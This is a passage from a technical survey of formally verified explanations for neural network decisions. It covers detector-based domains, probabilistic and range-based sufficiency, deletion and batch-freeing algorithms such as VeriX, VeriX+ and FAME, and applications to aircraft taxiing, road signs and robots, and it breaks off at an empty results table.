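Nobody can write down a constraint that separates realistic photographs from all other arrays of pixels. The alternative is to train a second model, a detector, to recognise inputs that resemble the data. Amir and colleagues define sufficiency relative to such a detector π, which outputs 1 for inputs it accepts:

for every x in F: if xᵢ = vᵢ for every feature i in S, and π(x) = 1, then N(x) = N(v).

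In the digits example, this removes the cats. But the verifier must then also reason about the detector, which may be much more complicated than the classifier. Consider a trivial classifier that answers "yes" for one particular image and "no" for all others. All the difficulty then comes from the detector, because any change to that image changes the decision, so a set of its pixels is sufficient exactly when the detector rejects every other image that contains them.

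Amir and colleagues prove that this happens in general. For a decision tree, deciding whether an explanation of a given size exists is NP-complete. Adding a neural network as the detector makes the problem Σ₂ᵖ-complete, which computer scientists believe is harder. It would probably remain intractable even if a verifier answered every query instantly. For a linear classifier, adding the detector changes the problem from efficiently solvable to Σ₂ᵖ-complete. If the classifier is a neural network, the problem is already in the harder class and stays there, because one larger network can represent both the classifier and the detector. These results concern the worst case, and the larger network may still take longer to verify in practice.

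For a safety-critical system, an inaccurate detector is a more serious problem than a slow one. If the detector accepts unrealistic images, the explanation may contain unnecessary pixels, but the guarantee still holds for realistic images. If it rejects realistic images, the proof doesn't cover them, and the network may decide differently on them. A detector that has seen few snow-covered road signs could easily reject them, so the proof would leave out the rare conditions that worry engineers most. Amir and colleagues acknowledge that detecting unusual inputs is hard and that a detector only approximates the intended domain.

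One remedy is to run the same detector in the car as a monitor. If the car switches to a simple backup system whenever the detector rejects an input, the network acts only on inputs the proof covers, even if the detector is wrong about what is realistic. This works only if the backup is safe and the detector does not reject too many ordinary images.

### Guarantees that hold with high probability

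Allowing some exceptions can also make explanations shorter. *Unifying Formal Explanations* defines a probabilistic version of sufficiency, in which the decision must stay the same with at least a chosen probability when the features in S keep their values and the others vary at random.

Suppose each free sensor in the braking network reads 0 or 1 with equal probability, independently of the others. With the camera at 1, the car fails to brake only if the radar and lidar both read 0, so it brakes with probability 3/4. The camera is therefore a sufficient explanation at a threshold of 70%, but not at 90%.

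The answer also depends on the assumed probabilities. If the radar agrees with the camera 99% of the time, and the lidar still reads 0 or 1 with equal probability, the car brakes in 99.5% of cases where the camera reads 1. The same explanation now passes a 95% threshold, although the network is unchanged. The car fails to brake only when the radar disagrees with the camera, which is also when a sensor is most likely to be faulty.

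With probabilistic explanations, unlike strict ones, adding a feature can make a sufficient set insufficient. In the simplified accident, the input is (0, 1, 0) and the car drives on. With the radar at 0 and the other sensors equally likely to read 0 or 1, the car drives on with probability 3/4. Fixing the camera at 1 as well lowers this to 1/2, because a lidar reading of 1 would now make the car brake. At a threshold of 70%, {radar} is therefore sufficient but {radar, camera} is not. This means a verifier can't confirm that a set is minimal by testing the removal of one feature at a time. *Unifying Formal Explanations* cites a proof by Arenas and colleagues that finding a minimal probabilistic explanation is NP-hard even for decision trees, whose strict minimal explanations are easy to find.

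Averaging over all decisions restores this property. *Unifying Formal Explanations* proves that the average probability of preserving the decision never falls when another feature is fixed. In the braking network, this average over the eight possible inputs is 13/16 when only the radar reading is fixed and 14/16 when the camera reading is fixed too. But the average describes the network as a whole, and an accident investigator needs to know about one decision.

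A strict guarantee rules out every counterexample in the domain, while a probabilistic one allows some and does not identify them. La Malfa and colleagues tested how much this matters for anchors, which are sets of features chosen by sampling. On one collection of film reviews, a network's decisions stayed the same in 99.6% of random variations on average, but only 12.5% of the anchors were provably sufficient when the words outside the anchor could vary within their boxes. For a second type of network, the figures were 99.5% and 0%. These results show that nearly every explanation can have counterexamples even when the average probability is very high. They do not show that most anchors would fail on real text, because some of the counterexamples may be points that match no word.

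Even a probability of 1 is weaker than a strict guarantee, because it can hold despite isolated failures, such as the single corner where the braking network fails at ε = 0.5. One missed point hardly matters if readings really are random. The greater problem, as with test results, is that it is hard to know how readings are distributed on the road.

### Ranges in place of fixed values

The explanations so far keep their own features at exact values, so they apply to few other occasions. Rocha Filho, Rocha Neto and Rocha (2026), in *Generalizing Logic-based Explanations for Machine Learning Classifiers via Optimization*, point out that a medical finding is less informative if it holds only for patients who are 180 cm tall and 56 years old than if it holds from 175 to 185 cm and from 50 to 60 years. *Delivering Inflated Explanations* (2023) starts from a minimal explanation S and gives each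 of its features a set of values Eᵢ, which includes the actual value, such that

for every x in F: if xᵢ is in Eᵢ for every feature i in S, then N(x) = N(v).

The aim is to make these sets as large as possible. At (1, 1, 1), the explanation "the radar reads 1" expands to "the radar reads more than 0.5". Explaining this single decision thus produces the safety requirement from an earlier section, which engineers had to think of in advance.

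With two features, the ranges the guarantee covers depend on the order in which they are expanded. If the radar may read anything, the car is certain to brake only when the camera and lidar readings add up to more than 1.5. An algorithm that expands the camera's range first can extend it down to just above 0.5, but the lidar reading must then stay at exactly 1. Expanding both ranges together allows each reading to be anything above 0.75, which covers many more situations.

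Rocha Filho and colleagues designed two methods that use optimisation instead of widening each range in small steps. The first pushes each limit as far as it can go before moving to the next, which can leave too little room to expand the ranges of later features. The second restrains some of the early expansions. On 12 datasets, with linear classifiers and small neural networks, the second method's explanations covered up to 72.60% more cases and took 55.65% more computing time.

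Ranges for separate features still cannot express the condition that the camera and lidar readings add up to more than 1.5. That condition covers twice the area of the square in which both readings exceed 0.75. Kolárik and colleagues allow any formula that guarantees the decision, and call the result a space explanation. They note that more general formulas are often harder to read. The most general formula for braking is that the network's score is above 0, so Rudin's objection applies here too.

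### Rain, glare and failed sensors

Wu and colleagues used ε = 5% for a network that estimates an aircraft's position on a taxiway from camera images. Their proof keeps every pixel in the explanation unchanged, whereas a change in brightness due to the weather would alter those pixels too. The proof therefore does not support their suggestion that modest disturbances like this would not compromise taxiing. It would cover a disturbance to the whole image only if the explanation were empty.

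A ball of radius ε represents rain and glare poorly. It excludes glare that turns a dark pixel white, which is far more than a 5% change. It also includes many patterns that no weather would produce, in which neighbouring pixels brighten and darken independently, and any of these patterns can add pixels to the explanation. An explanation that allows changes of any size covers glare, provided that the glare falls only on free pixels.

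The ball better matches measurement noise, where each reading has a small error with a known limit. But noise also affects the features in the explanation, so engineers need either an empty explanation or one that gives ranges.

A failed sensor can change its own reading by any amount but doesn't affect the others. Setting ε = 1 includes this case, but it also lets all the free sensors fail at once. To study single failures, engineers can choose a domain in which at most one of the three readings differs from (1, 1, 1). The score then never falls below 0.5, so the explanation is empty and the car brakes whichever sensor fails. The proof takes three queries, one for each sensor.

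The same approach could work for fog. If fog multiplies the camera and lidar readings by the same factor t and does not affect the radar, the domain consists of the inputs (1, t, t) with t between 0 and 1, and the car brakes on all of them. The proof applies to real fog only to the extent that this description is accurate, which engineers can test by driving through fog and recording the sensor readings.

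## How a provably sufficient explanation is computed

Once engineers have chosen a domain, a verifier can check any proposed explanation with a single query. Trying every possible explanation is infeasible, however, because the 784 pixels of a small greyscale image form about 10^236 sets. Most methods therefore start from the set of all features, which is always sufficient, and remove features as long as a verifier can prove that the decision stays the same.

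### Removing one feature at a time

The basic procedure is called the deletion algorithm. It starts with every feature fixed at its actual value and goes through the features in some order. At each step it frees one more feature and uses the verifier to check whether the decision can now change. If the verifier proves that it cannot (UNSAT), the feature stays free. If the verifier finds an input with a different decision (SAT), the algorithm fixes the feature again and keeps it in the explanation. Chinneck and Dravnieks described a procedure of this kind in 1991 for finding which constraints in a linear program contradict each other. *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (2026) still presents the deletion algorithm as the standard one for neural networks.

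Here is the algorithm applied to the braking network at (1, 1, 1). It processes the sensors in the order radar, camera, lidar, and free sensors can take any value from 0 to 1.

| Sensor tested | Free during the test | Lowest score | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| radar | radar | 0 + 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 | stays free |
| camera | radar, camera | 0 + 0 − 0.5 = −0.5, at (0, 0, 1) | kept |
| lidar | radar, lidar | 0 + 0 − 0.5 = −0.5, at (0, 1, 0) | kept |

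The explanation is {camera, lidar}. In the reverse order, the algorithm frees the lidar and then the camera, because a radar reading of 1 keeps the score at 0.5 or more. Freeing the radar too could lower the score to −0.5, so the algorithm keeps it fixed and the explanation is {radar}.

One might expect the algorithm to need a second pass, since it frees some features after it has decided to keep others. It doesn't. When it kept the camera, the verifier had found the input (0, 0, 1), which differs from the original only in the camera and in a sensor that was already free. Freeing more sensors later cannot rule that input out, so the camera is still needed at the end. The same reasoning applies to every kept feature, which makes the final set minimal after one query per feature. (It does not apply to the probabilistic explanations of the previous section, where freeing a feature can restore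 a guarantee that had failed.)

For each kept feature, the input that the verifier found is also a counterfactual, so no extra computation is needed. In the table, (0, 0, 1) shows that the car would not have braked without the radar and camera signals, and (0, 1, 0) shows the same for the radar and lidar signals. These pairs happen to be the two contrastive explanations. In a large network, a counterfactual usually changes many free features as well, including some that make no difference, but it can still be informative. For a handwritten 1, Wu and colleagues used the counterfactuals to sort the pixels of the explanation into those that ruled out an 8, a 5 and a 2.

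### Choosing the order

The deletion algorithm can return any minimal explanation, provided that the features outside it come first in the order. The braking network has six possible orders. The two that begin with the radar lead to {camera, lidar}, and the other four lead to {radar}. With 784 pixels there are too many orders to try, so the order has to be based on a good guess about which features can be deleted.

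VeriX, the tool by Wu and colleagues, makes this guess by measuring sensitivity. It sets each pixel to zero, or inverts its brightness, and records how far the network's score for its decision falls. It then tests the least sensitive pixels first. For handwritten digits, with changes of up to 5% per pixel, the explanations averaged 180.6 of 784 pixels and took 175 seconds each, compared with 294.2 pixels and 157 seconds when the pixels were tested in random order. The order mattered less for road signs, where the changes were at most 0.5% and the explanations averaged 357.0 pixels when ordered by sensitivity and 383.5 in random order.

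Sensitivity is a heuristic score, much like those criticised in earlier sections, but here a misleading score can only make the explanation larger, not incorrect. Scores that are unreliable as explanations can therefore still be useful for choosing the order in which features are checked. When Bassan and colleagues ordered the pixels of digits by their Shapley values, the explanations averaged 175.7 pixels, compared with 153.2 for sensitivity and 231.5 for going through the image in sequence, although the sizes varied widely between images.

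The hints can also fail. On the braking network at (1, 1, 1), setting any one sensor to 0 lowers the score by exactly 1, so all three sensors look equally important. Yet testing the radar first gives an explanation twice as large as testing it last. Sensitivity measures one feature at a time, so it doesn't show that the camera and the lidar only count together.

Another method searches directly for a minimum explanation, using the fact that every sufficient explanation shares a feature with every contrastive one. It collects contrastive explanations from counterexamples and repeatedly proposes the smallest set that shares a feature with each of them. Suppose it has found {radar, camera} and proposes {camera}. The verifier rejects this, and the counterexample yields {radar, lidar}. The smallest set that shares a feature with both is {radar}, which the verifier accepts. No smaller explanation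 can exist, because it too would have to share a feature with both. Wu and colleagues found such methods too slow for large networks and inputs with many features, so VeriX instead computes a minimal explanation using a good feature order.

### When the verifier cannot decide

A verifier that only computes bounds will sometimes fail to prove a guarantee that holds. The deletion algorithm then keeps the feature it is testing, as it would if the verifier had found a counterexample. Because the algorithm frees a feature only when the verifier finds a proof, the explanation is still sufficient, but it may contain unnecessary features.

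For example, ReLU(z) is never less than z, so a simple verifier could replace the second neuron of the braking network with x2 + x3 − 1 and use the bound

y ≥ x1 + x2 + x3 − 1.5.

Suppose the algorithm tests the sensors in the order lidar, camera, radar. With the lidar free, the bound guarantees a score of at least 0.5, so the algorithm drops the lidar. With the camera free too, the bound guarantees only −0.5, although the true lowest score is 0.5. The verifier therefore cannot prove that the camera is unnecessary, and the algorithm keeps it. The algorithm also keeps the radar and returns {radar, camera}, which is sufficient but not minimal.

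When Wu and colleagues ran VeriX with an incomplete verifier, the average explanation for a digit grew from 180.6 to 330.8 pixels, while the time fell from 175 to 106 seconds. For road signs, the explanations grew only from 357.0 to 385.2 pixels, probably because bounds are tighter when the permitted changes are small, and the time hardly changed. Even a complete verifier can leave queries undecided if it has a time limit, which was 300 seconds per query in these experiments. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks*, from 2025, therefore lists undecided features separately from those that have a counterexample.

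Incomplete verifiers can handle much larger networks. The digit network in the main VeriX experiments had only two hidden layers of ten neurons each. With the incomplete verifier, VeriX also explained decisions by a digit classifier with 50,960 ReLUs, in about half an hour per image, and by a road-sign classifier with 106,416 ReLUs, in almost two and a half hours.

An algorithm can also compute quick bounds first and call an exact solver only if they are inconclusive. Gomes and colleagues illustrate this with a network that has two inputs, 0.7 and 0.2, and two classes. With the second input free, the winning class scores at least 1.1 and the other class at most 1.0, so the bounds are enough to free that input. With only the first input free, the bounds for the two classes overlap, so the solver is needed. If the first input is 0, both classes score 0.2, so that input has to stay fixed. Even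 when the solver is needed, the bounds reduce its work by showing that some ReLUs can only be in one state, so the solver doesn't have to consider both states for them.

This method gives the same explanations as the solver alone. On one network with six layers of 12 neurons, it cut the total time for 180 explanations by 89%, from 3,505 to 376 seconds. It was often slower on small networks. The added work seems to be more than the "minimal overhead" Gomes and colleagues describe. For their largest digit network, the solver's time fell from 9,152 seconds to 0.13, but the total fell only from 9,171 to 2,513, so nearly all of the remaining time must have gone into computing bounds and simplifying constraints.

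### Testing features in groups

Testing pixels one by one is wasteful if hundreds in a row turn out to be unnecessary. *Better Verified Explanations with Applications to Incorrectness and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2024) presents VeriX+, a faster version of VeriX. It splits the ordered list of features in half and checks whether it can free the whole first half at once. If it can, one query replaces hundreds. If not, it splits that half again, and continues until it has either freed each feature or found that the feature must stay in the explanation. It then processes the second half the same way.

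This version of binary search gives the same explanation as testing the features one at a time. If the algorithm can free a group of features together, it could also have freed them one after another, because each smaller set of free features allows fewer changes. In the order lidar, camera, radar, one query frees the lidar and camera together and a second shows that the radar must stay, so the algorithm needs two queries instead of three. In the order radar, camera, lidar, the first query fails to free the radar and camera together, and the algorithm needs four queries in total. Binary search therefore works best when the ordering puts most of the unnecessary features next to each other.

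VeriX+ also chooses the order better. It lets each pixel vary within the permitted radius, rather than deleting or inverting it, and computes a lower bound on the score of the network's decision. Pixels with the highest bounds come first, since varying them seems to lower the score least. A third change saves time within each query. To show that a digit remains a 2, a verifier must rule out nine other digits, and VeriX+ starts with the one that the network scores highest after 2. If the decision can change, a counterexample is most likely to be found there, and finding one lets the verifier skip the other digits.

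The table compares the original VeriX with VeriX+ with all three changes enabled. Some layers in the convolutional networks apply the same small set of weights to every patch of the image. CIFAR-10 is a collection of small colour photographs of animals and vehicles.

| Network | VeriX: pixels | VeriX: seconds | VeriX+: pixels | VeriX+: seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, fully connected | 186.7 | 92 | 179.5 | 28 |
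| Digits, convolutional | 105.7 | 439 | 100.8 | 42 |
| Road signs, fully connected | 529.4 | 615 | 333.6 | 150 |
| Road signs, convolutional | 569.0 | 1,898 | 355.8 | 251 |
| CIFAR-10, fully connected | 588.9 | 438 | 465.8 | 239 |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | 664.8 | 1,617 | 553.5 | 371 |

The smaller explanations come entirely from the new order, while binary search accounts for most of the time saved. On the convolutional digit network, binary search alone cut the time from 399 to 46 seconds without changing any explanations.

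VeriX+ can also use an older algorithm, QuickXplain, in place of binary search. If QuickXplain can't free the first half, it tries the second half before splitting either, which can lead to a different explanation. Suppose it receives the order radar, camera, lidar and puts the first two in one group. It can't free the radar and camera together, so it frees the lidar, then the camera, and returns {radar}. Binary search would have returned {camera, lidar}. QuickXplain reduced the explanations for the fully connected road-sign network from 529.4 to 485.0 pixels with the old sensitivity order, but with the new order it hardly changed their size and took longer.

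The experiments also suggest that the size of an explanation can help detect wrong decisions. On the fully connected digit network, explanations averaged 177 pixels when the network was right and 399 when it was wrong. Wu and colleagues trained a simple classifier to recognise wrong decisions from the explanation's size and the network's confidence. The classifier was right 82% of the time for digits and 73% for road signs, on samples in which half the network's decisions were wrong. An unusually large explanation may therefore be a reason to look at a decision more closely, though explanation size cannot prove that any particular decision is right.

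### Freeing a whole batch with one bound

In all these methods, each query depends on the results of earlier ones. Testing every feature separately in parallel and then freeing all those that pass can give a false explanation. At (1, 1, 1), each sensor of the braking network passes on its own, because the score never falls below 0.5 when the other two read 1. Freeing all three would leave an empty explanation, which is false because the car does not brake at (0, 0, 0).

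However, processors can safely work in parallel to identify features that must be kept. Once the radar is free, one processor can test the camera while another tests the lidar. Each finds a counterexample, so both sensors must stay in the explanation, because a counterexample remains valid when other features become free.

*FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to free many features at once. The method, developed at Airbus, the French research institute IRT Saint-Exupéry and the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, replaces the network with a linear bound. In a linear formula, the effects of the features add up, so the worst effect of changing a batch is the sum of the worst effects of its members.

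The bound from earlier, y ≥ x1 + x2 + x3 − 1.5, equals 1.5 at (1, 1, 1). Freeing a sensor can lower it by at most 1. One free sensor leaves at least 0.5, which proves that the car brakes, but two leave only −0.5, so this bound lets just one sensor go. Since a ReLU is never negative, another valid bound replaces the second neuron with 0:

y ≥ x1 − 0.5.

The second bound equals 0.5 at (1, 1, 1), and changing the camera or lidar reading does not affect it. Both readings can therefore be freed together, which proves that {radar} is sufficient. The second bound is more useful here than the first because it stays close to the true score when the camera and lidar readings fall, even though only the first is exact at (1, 1, 1).

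With more than two classes, the method needs one such bound for each rival class i. Let bᵢ be an upper bound on the rival's score minus the winner's score at the actual input, and let cᵢⱼ be the most that changing feature j can add to it. The features in a batch A can all go free if

bᵢ + Σ cᵢⱼ ≤ 0 for every rival class i,

where the sum runs over the features j in A. Boumazouza and colleagues call this a batch certificate. Finding the largest batch that satisfies it is a form of the knapsack problem, in which each feature uses up part of the winner's lead over each rival. FAME uses a quick approximation that starts with the feature whose largest share of any lead is smallest.

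In an example from the paper, the winner leads one rival by 10 and another by 20. Freeing the first feature would use up 2 of the first lead and 8 of the second. The second feature would use up 7 and 4, and the third 3 and 3. The largest share of either lead that each feature would use up is 40%, 70% and 30%, respectively. FAME starts with the smallest share, so it frees the third feature and then the first, which together use up 5 of the first lead and 11 of the second. Freeing the second feature as well would raise the total for the first lead to 12, more than the available 10, so that feature stays fixed for now.

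When every pixel may vary at once, linear bounds on a deep network are usually too loose to free many pixels. FAME therefore also computes bounds that hold when any m or fewer pixels vary, and uses them to free a batch of at most m pixels. For example, if only one sensor of the braking network can differ from (1, 1, 1), the camera and lidar readings always add up to at least 1, so the second neuron never switches off and the first bound is exact. After freeing a batch, FAME computes new bounds that let the freed pixels and at most m others vary, and it repeats this until it can free no more batches. Finally, it tests the remaining pixels one at a time, still using only bounds.

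The result is sufficient, but it is minimal only in the sense that these bounds cannot free any other pixel on its own. To get a truly minimal explanation, FAME can first use fast searches for counterexamples to identify pixels that must stay, then pass the result to VeriX+ for exact checks. The next table compares VeriX+ alone, FAME alone, and FAME followed by these exact checks, with permitted changes of 5% for digits and 1% for road signs.

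| Network | VeriX+: pixels | VeriX+: seconds | FAME: pixels | FAME: seconds | FAME and exact checks: pixels | FAME and exact checks: seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, fully connected | 280.2 | 13.9 | 225.1 | 8.8 | 224.4 | 13.7 |
| Digits, convolutional | 159.8 | 56.7 | 122.1 | 5.6 | 113.5 | 33.8 |
| Road signs, fully connected | 313.4 | 56.2 | 332.7 | 5.3 | 332.7 | 9.3 |
| Road signs, convolutional | 338.3 | 185.0 | 322.4 | 7.4 | 322.4 | 138.1 |

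FAME alone was faster on all four networks, by a factor of 25 on the last. On the fully connected road-sign network, its explanations were about 6% larger than those of VeriX+, although Boumazouza and colleagues write that FAME consistently produces smaller ones. The exact checks removed less than one pixel on average from the explanations for three of the networks, so FAME had already used its bounds to free almost every pixel that the exact checks could. On the fully connected road-sign network, a single round of batch freeing left 243 pixels while repeated rounds left 333, which is puzzling because repeated rounds should free at least as many.

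FAME removes the need to fix a traversal order in advance, which Boumazouza and colleagues describe as eliminating the order. It still ranks the features as it runs, and the ranking can determine which explanation it produces. Under the first bound for the braking network, all three sensors tie. If FAME happens to free the radar first, the explanation must contain both the camera and the lidar.

The largest test used a residual network, in which some connections skip over layers. It had five convolutional layers and two fully connected ones, and classified CIFAR-10 photographs of 1,024 pixels. VeriX+ with exact checks ran out of time or memory on this network. With changes of up to 2/255 per colour value, a single round of FAME freed 5.5 pixels on average. Repeated rounds freed 476, or 46% of the image, in about 32 minutes. For the full procedure, which also tests single pixels, the paper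 reports an average of only 241 freed pixels. Further tests cannot make free pixels necessary again, so the two averages probably cover different sets of images. Repeated rounds still left an average of 548 pixels in the explanation, and without exact checks nobody knows how many of them are needed.

### Explaining a smaller network first

Bassan and colleagues reduce the computation each query needs by running it on a smaller network. Their 2025 method removes groups of neurons that behave similarly and replaces their contribution to the next layer with a range wide enough to cover every value it could take. The smaller network therefore produces a range for each class's score that always contains the original network's score. If the lowest possible score of the winning class is above the highest possible score of every other class, the original network's decision cannot change. Any explanation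 sufficient for the smaller network is therefore sufficient for the original.

For the braking network, one could replace the second neuron with the range from 0 to 1, which covers all its possible outputs. The score then lies between x1 − 0.5 and x1 + 0.5. With the radar at 1, the score is at least 0.5, so half of the network is enough to prove that {radar} is sufficient.

The smaller network can also raise false alarms. With only the radar free, it allows a score of −0.5 at (0, 1, 1), but the original network gives 0.5 there and the car brakes. The algorithm detects this by running the original network on the counterexample. If the decision really changes, the feature must stay. If not, the algorithm restores some of the neurons it removed and asks again, which computer scientists call refinement. (The actual method computes new ranges for every query. It would avoid this false alarm, because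 with the camera and lidar fixed at 1 the second neuron can only output 1.)

In the experiments, the algorithm started with 10% of the neurons and restored another 10% at each refinement, up to the whole network if necessary. Given enough time, it returns the same minimal explanation as the deletion algorithm run on the original network, if both process the pixels in the same order. The average time per image fell from 208 to 122 seconds for digits, from 1,838 to 1,181 for CIFAR-10, and from 23,504 to 10,235 for road signs, a reduction of 36% to 56%. The digit network had seven hidden layers of 200 neurons each, making it far larger than the one in the main VeriX experiments, but the permitted changes to digits were smaller, at 1% instead of 5%. The permitted changes to road signs were larger, at 1% instead of 0.5%, and those to CIFAR-10 images were 0.1%.

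The method is especially useful when time is limited. The deletion algorithm removes a feature only after a proof, so the remaining set is sufficient whenever the algorithm is stopped. A faster algorithm removes more features in the same time. After 100 seconds on a digit, explanations averaged 204 pixels, compared with 409 when every query used the original network. Always keeping just 10% of the neurons left 507 pixels, because the ranges were too wide to free many pixels. Refinement becomes more important towards the end of a run, when many features are already free and each query covers more possible inputs.

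## Explanations of aircraft taxiing, road-sign and robot networks

Handwritten digits are convenient for comparing algorithms, but recognizing them is not a safety-critical task. Researchers have also computed formal explanations for networks that locate an aircraft on a runway, read road signs and steer robots. These tasks are closer to safety-critical use, which raises the question of how an engineer could use the results.

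### An aircraft following the centreline

Wu and colleagues trained a network on the TaxiNet dataset to estimate how far an aircraft is from the centreline, so that a controller can steer it back. The network's inputs are pictures from a camera on the right wing, cropped to remove the sky and the aircraft's nose and then shrunk to 27 by 54 greyscale pixels. The dataset originated in *Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing* (Julian, Lee and Kochenderfer, 2020), which used a flight simulator to model a Cessna taxiing at 5 metres per second.

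Because the output is a number, the explanation guarantees that the estimate changes by at most δ while the free pixels vary by up to 5%. It does not limit the error in the original estimate. In one of the published examples, the aircraft was 1.75 m from the centreline and the network estimated 1.55 m, an error of 0.2 m. If δ were 0.5 m, an engineer could conclude that the estimate stays within 0.7 m of the true distance for every variation the proof covers.

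To judge whether that is good enough, the engineer needs a requirement for the whole aircraft. *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020) gives Boeing's requirement, which was to stay within 1.5 m of the centreline. If the controller steers until the estimate reads zero, a constant error of 0.7 m would put the aircraft 0.7 m off the centreline, which is within the limit. But the network's usual error may be larger. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) reuses a convolutional TaxiNet network from the VeriX work and reports a root mean squared error of 0.921. If that figure is in metres, an error of that size leaves less than 0.6 m for δ.

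The explanations include the painted centreline and the outline of a more distant line, as they should. In some pictures they also include a patch of empty tarmac at the bottom middle. Wu and colleagues explain that the network must take into account both the presence and the absence of the centreline. This reasoning is sound in principle, because if the line ran through that patch, the aircraft would be in a different position.

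The 5% radius makes the tarmac pixels in the explanation more worrying, though. Each is included because changing it by at most 5%, along with similar changes to the free pixels, can move the estimate by more than δ. Painting a white line on dark tarmac would change the pixels by far more than 5%, so the network is sensitive to changes much fainter than a painted line. However, the effect may require an unnatural pattern spread over hundreds of pixels, which might never occur on a real runway.

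An engineer should therefore investigate the tarmac. VeriX supplies an altered picture for every pixel in the explanation, and the engineer can check whether any of these pictures appears to show a damp patch or a tyre mark. The engineer can also add such marks to the simulator. *Formal Analysis and Redesign* did this with a tyre mark and found a negligible effect. It tested a different TaxiNet network, supplied by Boeing, so the result may not hold for the one that Wu and colleagues trained, but the same test would work on it.

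### Could "Stop" become "60 kph"?

An ordinary sufficient explanation of why a network classified a sign as "Stop" has to rule out every other sign, although some mistakes are much worse than others. *Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods* (Wang, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues, 2026) presents ViTaX, a method that considers one dangerous alternative at a time. In the paper's example, the network could most easily confuse "Stop" with "No passing", but the user wants to know about "60 kph".

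ViTaX returns a set A of features and guarantees that

lowest score for "Stop" > highest score for "60 kph",

where the two scores range over all images in which each feature in A changes by at most ε and everything else stays the same. Changing these features therefore cannot bring "60 kph" level with "Stop". It could still turn the sign into "No passing", because the condition does not mention any third class. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee may not extend to other classes, although they often summarise it as a promise that the original classification persists.

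To find A, ViTaX ranks the features by the size of their gradient for the dangerous class. It then uses binary search to find how many features from the top of the ranking can vary together before the guarantee fails. In an example with 16 features, the solver rejects the first 16 and the first 8, accepts the first 4, rejects the first 6 and accepts the first 5, so A contains five features. An image of 784 pixels needs about ten queries, compared with 784 for the deletion algorithm.

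This "even if" guarantee reverses sufficiency, because ViTaX lists the features that may vary while the others stay fixed, not the ones that must stay fixed. In the braking network at (1, 1, 1), all three gradients are equal, so any ranking is possible. Suppose the ranking is camera, radar, lidar and readings may take any value from 0 to 1. The car still brakes if only the camera reading changes, but it may not if the radar reading changes too, so the method returns {camera}. This set is not a sufficient explanation, but the remaining features, {radar, lidar}, form one because fixing them guarantees braking.

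Wang and colleagues compared ViTaX with VeriX on 100 correctly classified images from each dataset.

| | Digits: VeriX | Digits: ViTaX | Road signs: VeriX | Road signs: ViTaX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds per image | 699.9 | 11.9 | 1,536.3 | 47.2 |
| Features in the set | 472.3 | 121.5 | 765.0 | 30.6 |
| Fidelity | 0.16 | 0.56 | 0.10 | 0.78 |
| Trials in which the image did not turn into the target class | 99% | 97% | 93% | 70% |

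The gain in speed comes from answering a narrower question. Fidelity measures how much the worst changes to the selected features raise the score of the dangerous class, with a penalty if other classes score even higher. ViTaX should do well on this measure because it selects the features that most influence that score.

The set sizes should not be compared. A small VeriX set means that a few features are enough to guarantee the decision, while a small ViTaX set means that the guarantee fails once more than a few of the most sensitive features vary. Wang and colleagues treat smaller sets as better for both methods, but they also write that ViTaX finds a large set when the network is robust. In a test on a smaller network, replacing an exact solver with a less precise one shrank the average set from 129.66 to 111.46 features, which counts as an improvement by their measure but only means that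 the solver proved less.

For the last row of the table, Wang and colleagues kept the features in each set and replaced the rest of the image with parts of images from the dangerous class. On road signs, the network switched to the dangerous class in 30% of the trials with ViTaX, so the ViTaX set is often not a sufficient explanation. VeriX also failed in some trials, because its proofs cover only small changes to the free pixels.

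Some of the ViTaX results look sensible. For a "straight ahead" sign that might be misclassified as "turn right", ViTaX selected the side of the arrow's shaft where a right-pointing arrowhead would appear. On TaxiNet, it selected the white lines near the centre for a small shift in the output, and features further ahead for larger shifts. But ViTaX used the gradient to choose these features, and the solver proved only that they can change safely. The claim that they are the features most relevant to the mistake is still heuristic.

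For networks with up to 693,802 weights, ViTaX used a different solver, CP-Star, and took less than 70 seconds per image. Wang and colleagues take CP-Star from work on probabilistic robustness analysis, so its guarantees probably allow some exceptions. Their results also suggest this, because on the smaller network CP-Star certified 130.28 features on average, slightly more than the exact solver. A sound solver can never certify a larger set than an exact one, so if both solvers finished on the same images, at least one of the CP-Star sets was too large.

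With a sound solver and a radius of 10%, an engineer could conclude that changes of up to 10% in the selected pixels alone will not make the network output "60 kph" for this photograph. The proof does not cover a sticker that turns those pixels from red to white, or a shadow that also darkens the rest of the sign. A more useful question for the solver would be whether "60 kph" can match the original prediction's score when all the pixels vary at once. If it can, the engineer can look for a sufficient explanation that rules out only "60 kph". Every ordinary sufficient explanation also rules out "60 kph", so the smallest targeted explanation is never larger than the smallest ordinary one.

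### Robots that make a series of decisions

A robot's decision affects what its sensors detect next, so explaining one decision at a time leaves out part of the story. Bassan and colleagues extend sufficient explanations to a run of k decisions. They describe the robot's surroundings by transition rules, which state which inputs can follow from the current input and action. An explanation is a list of feature sets E₁, …, Eₖ, one for each step, such that

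for every sequence of inputs x¹, …, xᵏ that the transition rules allow: if each xᵗ matches the recorded input on the features in Eₜ, then the network chooses the recorded action at every step.

One of the two test systems, TurtleBot, is a small wheeled robot with nine inputs: seven lidar readings taken 30° apart, and the angle and distance to its target. When the robot turns right by 30°, six of the lidar readings shift by one place, the angle changes by a known amount and the distance stays the same. Eight of the nine inputs at the next step therefore follow from the current ones. If one lidar reading explains two successive turns, an explanation of the whole run needs to include it only once. Explaining each turn separately would list the reading twice, because that method does not use the transition rules. The longer explanation is still sufficient, but it may not be minimal.

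One could instead treat the run as a single decision by joining k copies of the network, but this makes every query much harder. Bassan and colleagues avoid this by going through the run in order. They first find a minimal explanation for the first action, with all later inputs fixed. This explanation guarantees the first action, so the query about the second action needs only one copy of the network and the transition rules that link the two steps. Later steps work the same way.

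Their best method for finding a minimum explanation starts with contrastive explanations of single steps. It traces each one backwards to see which earlier features would also have to change, and discards any explanation that the transition rules make impossible. It then computes the smallest set of features that includes at least one from every remaining contrastive explanation.

The other test system, GridWorld, is a simulated robot on a 10-by-10 grid. Its eight inputs are its own coordinates, its target's coordinates and four obstacle readings. The table gives the results for 931 runs. Each method's times and sizes are averages over the runs it solved within its time limit.

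| Aim | Method | Seconds | Features | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
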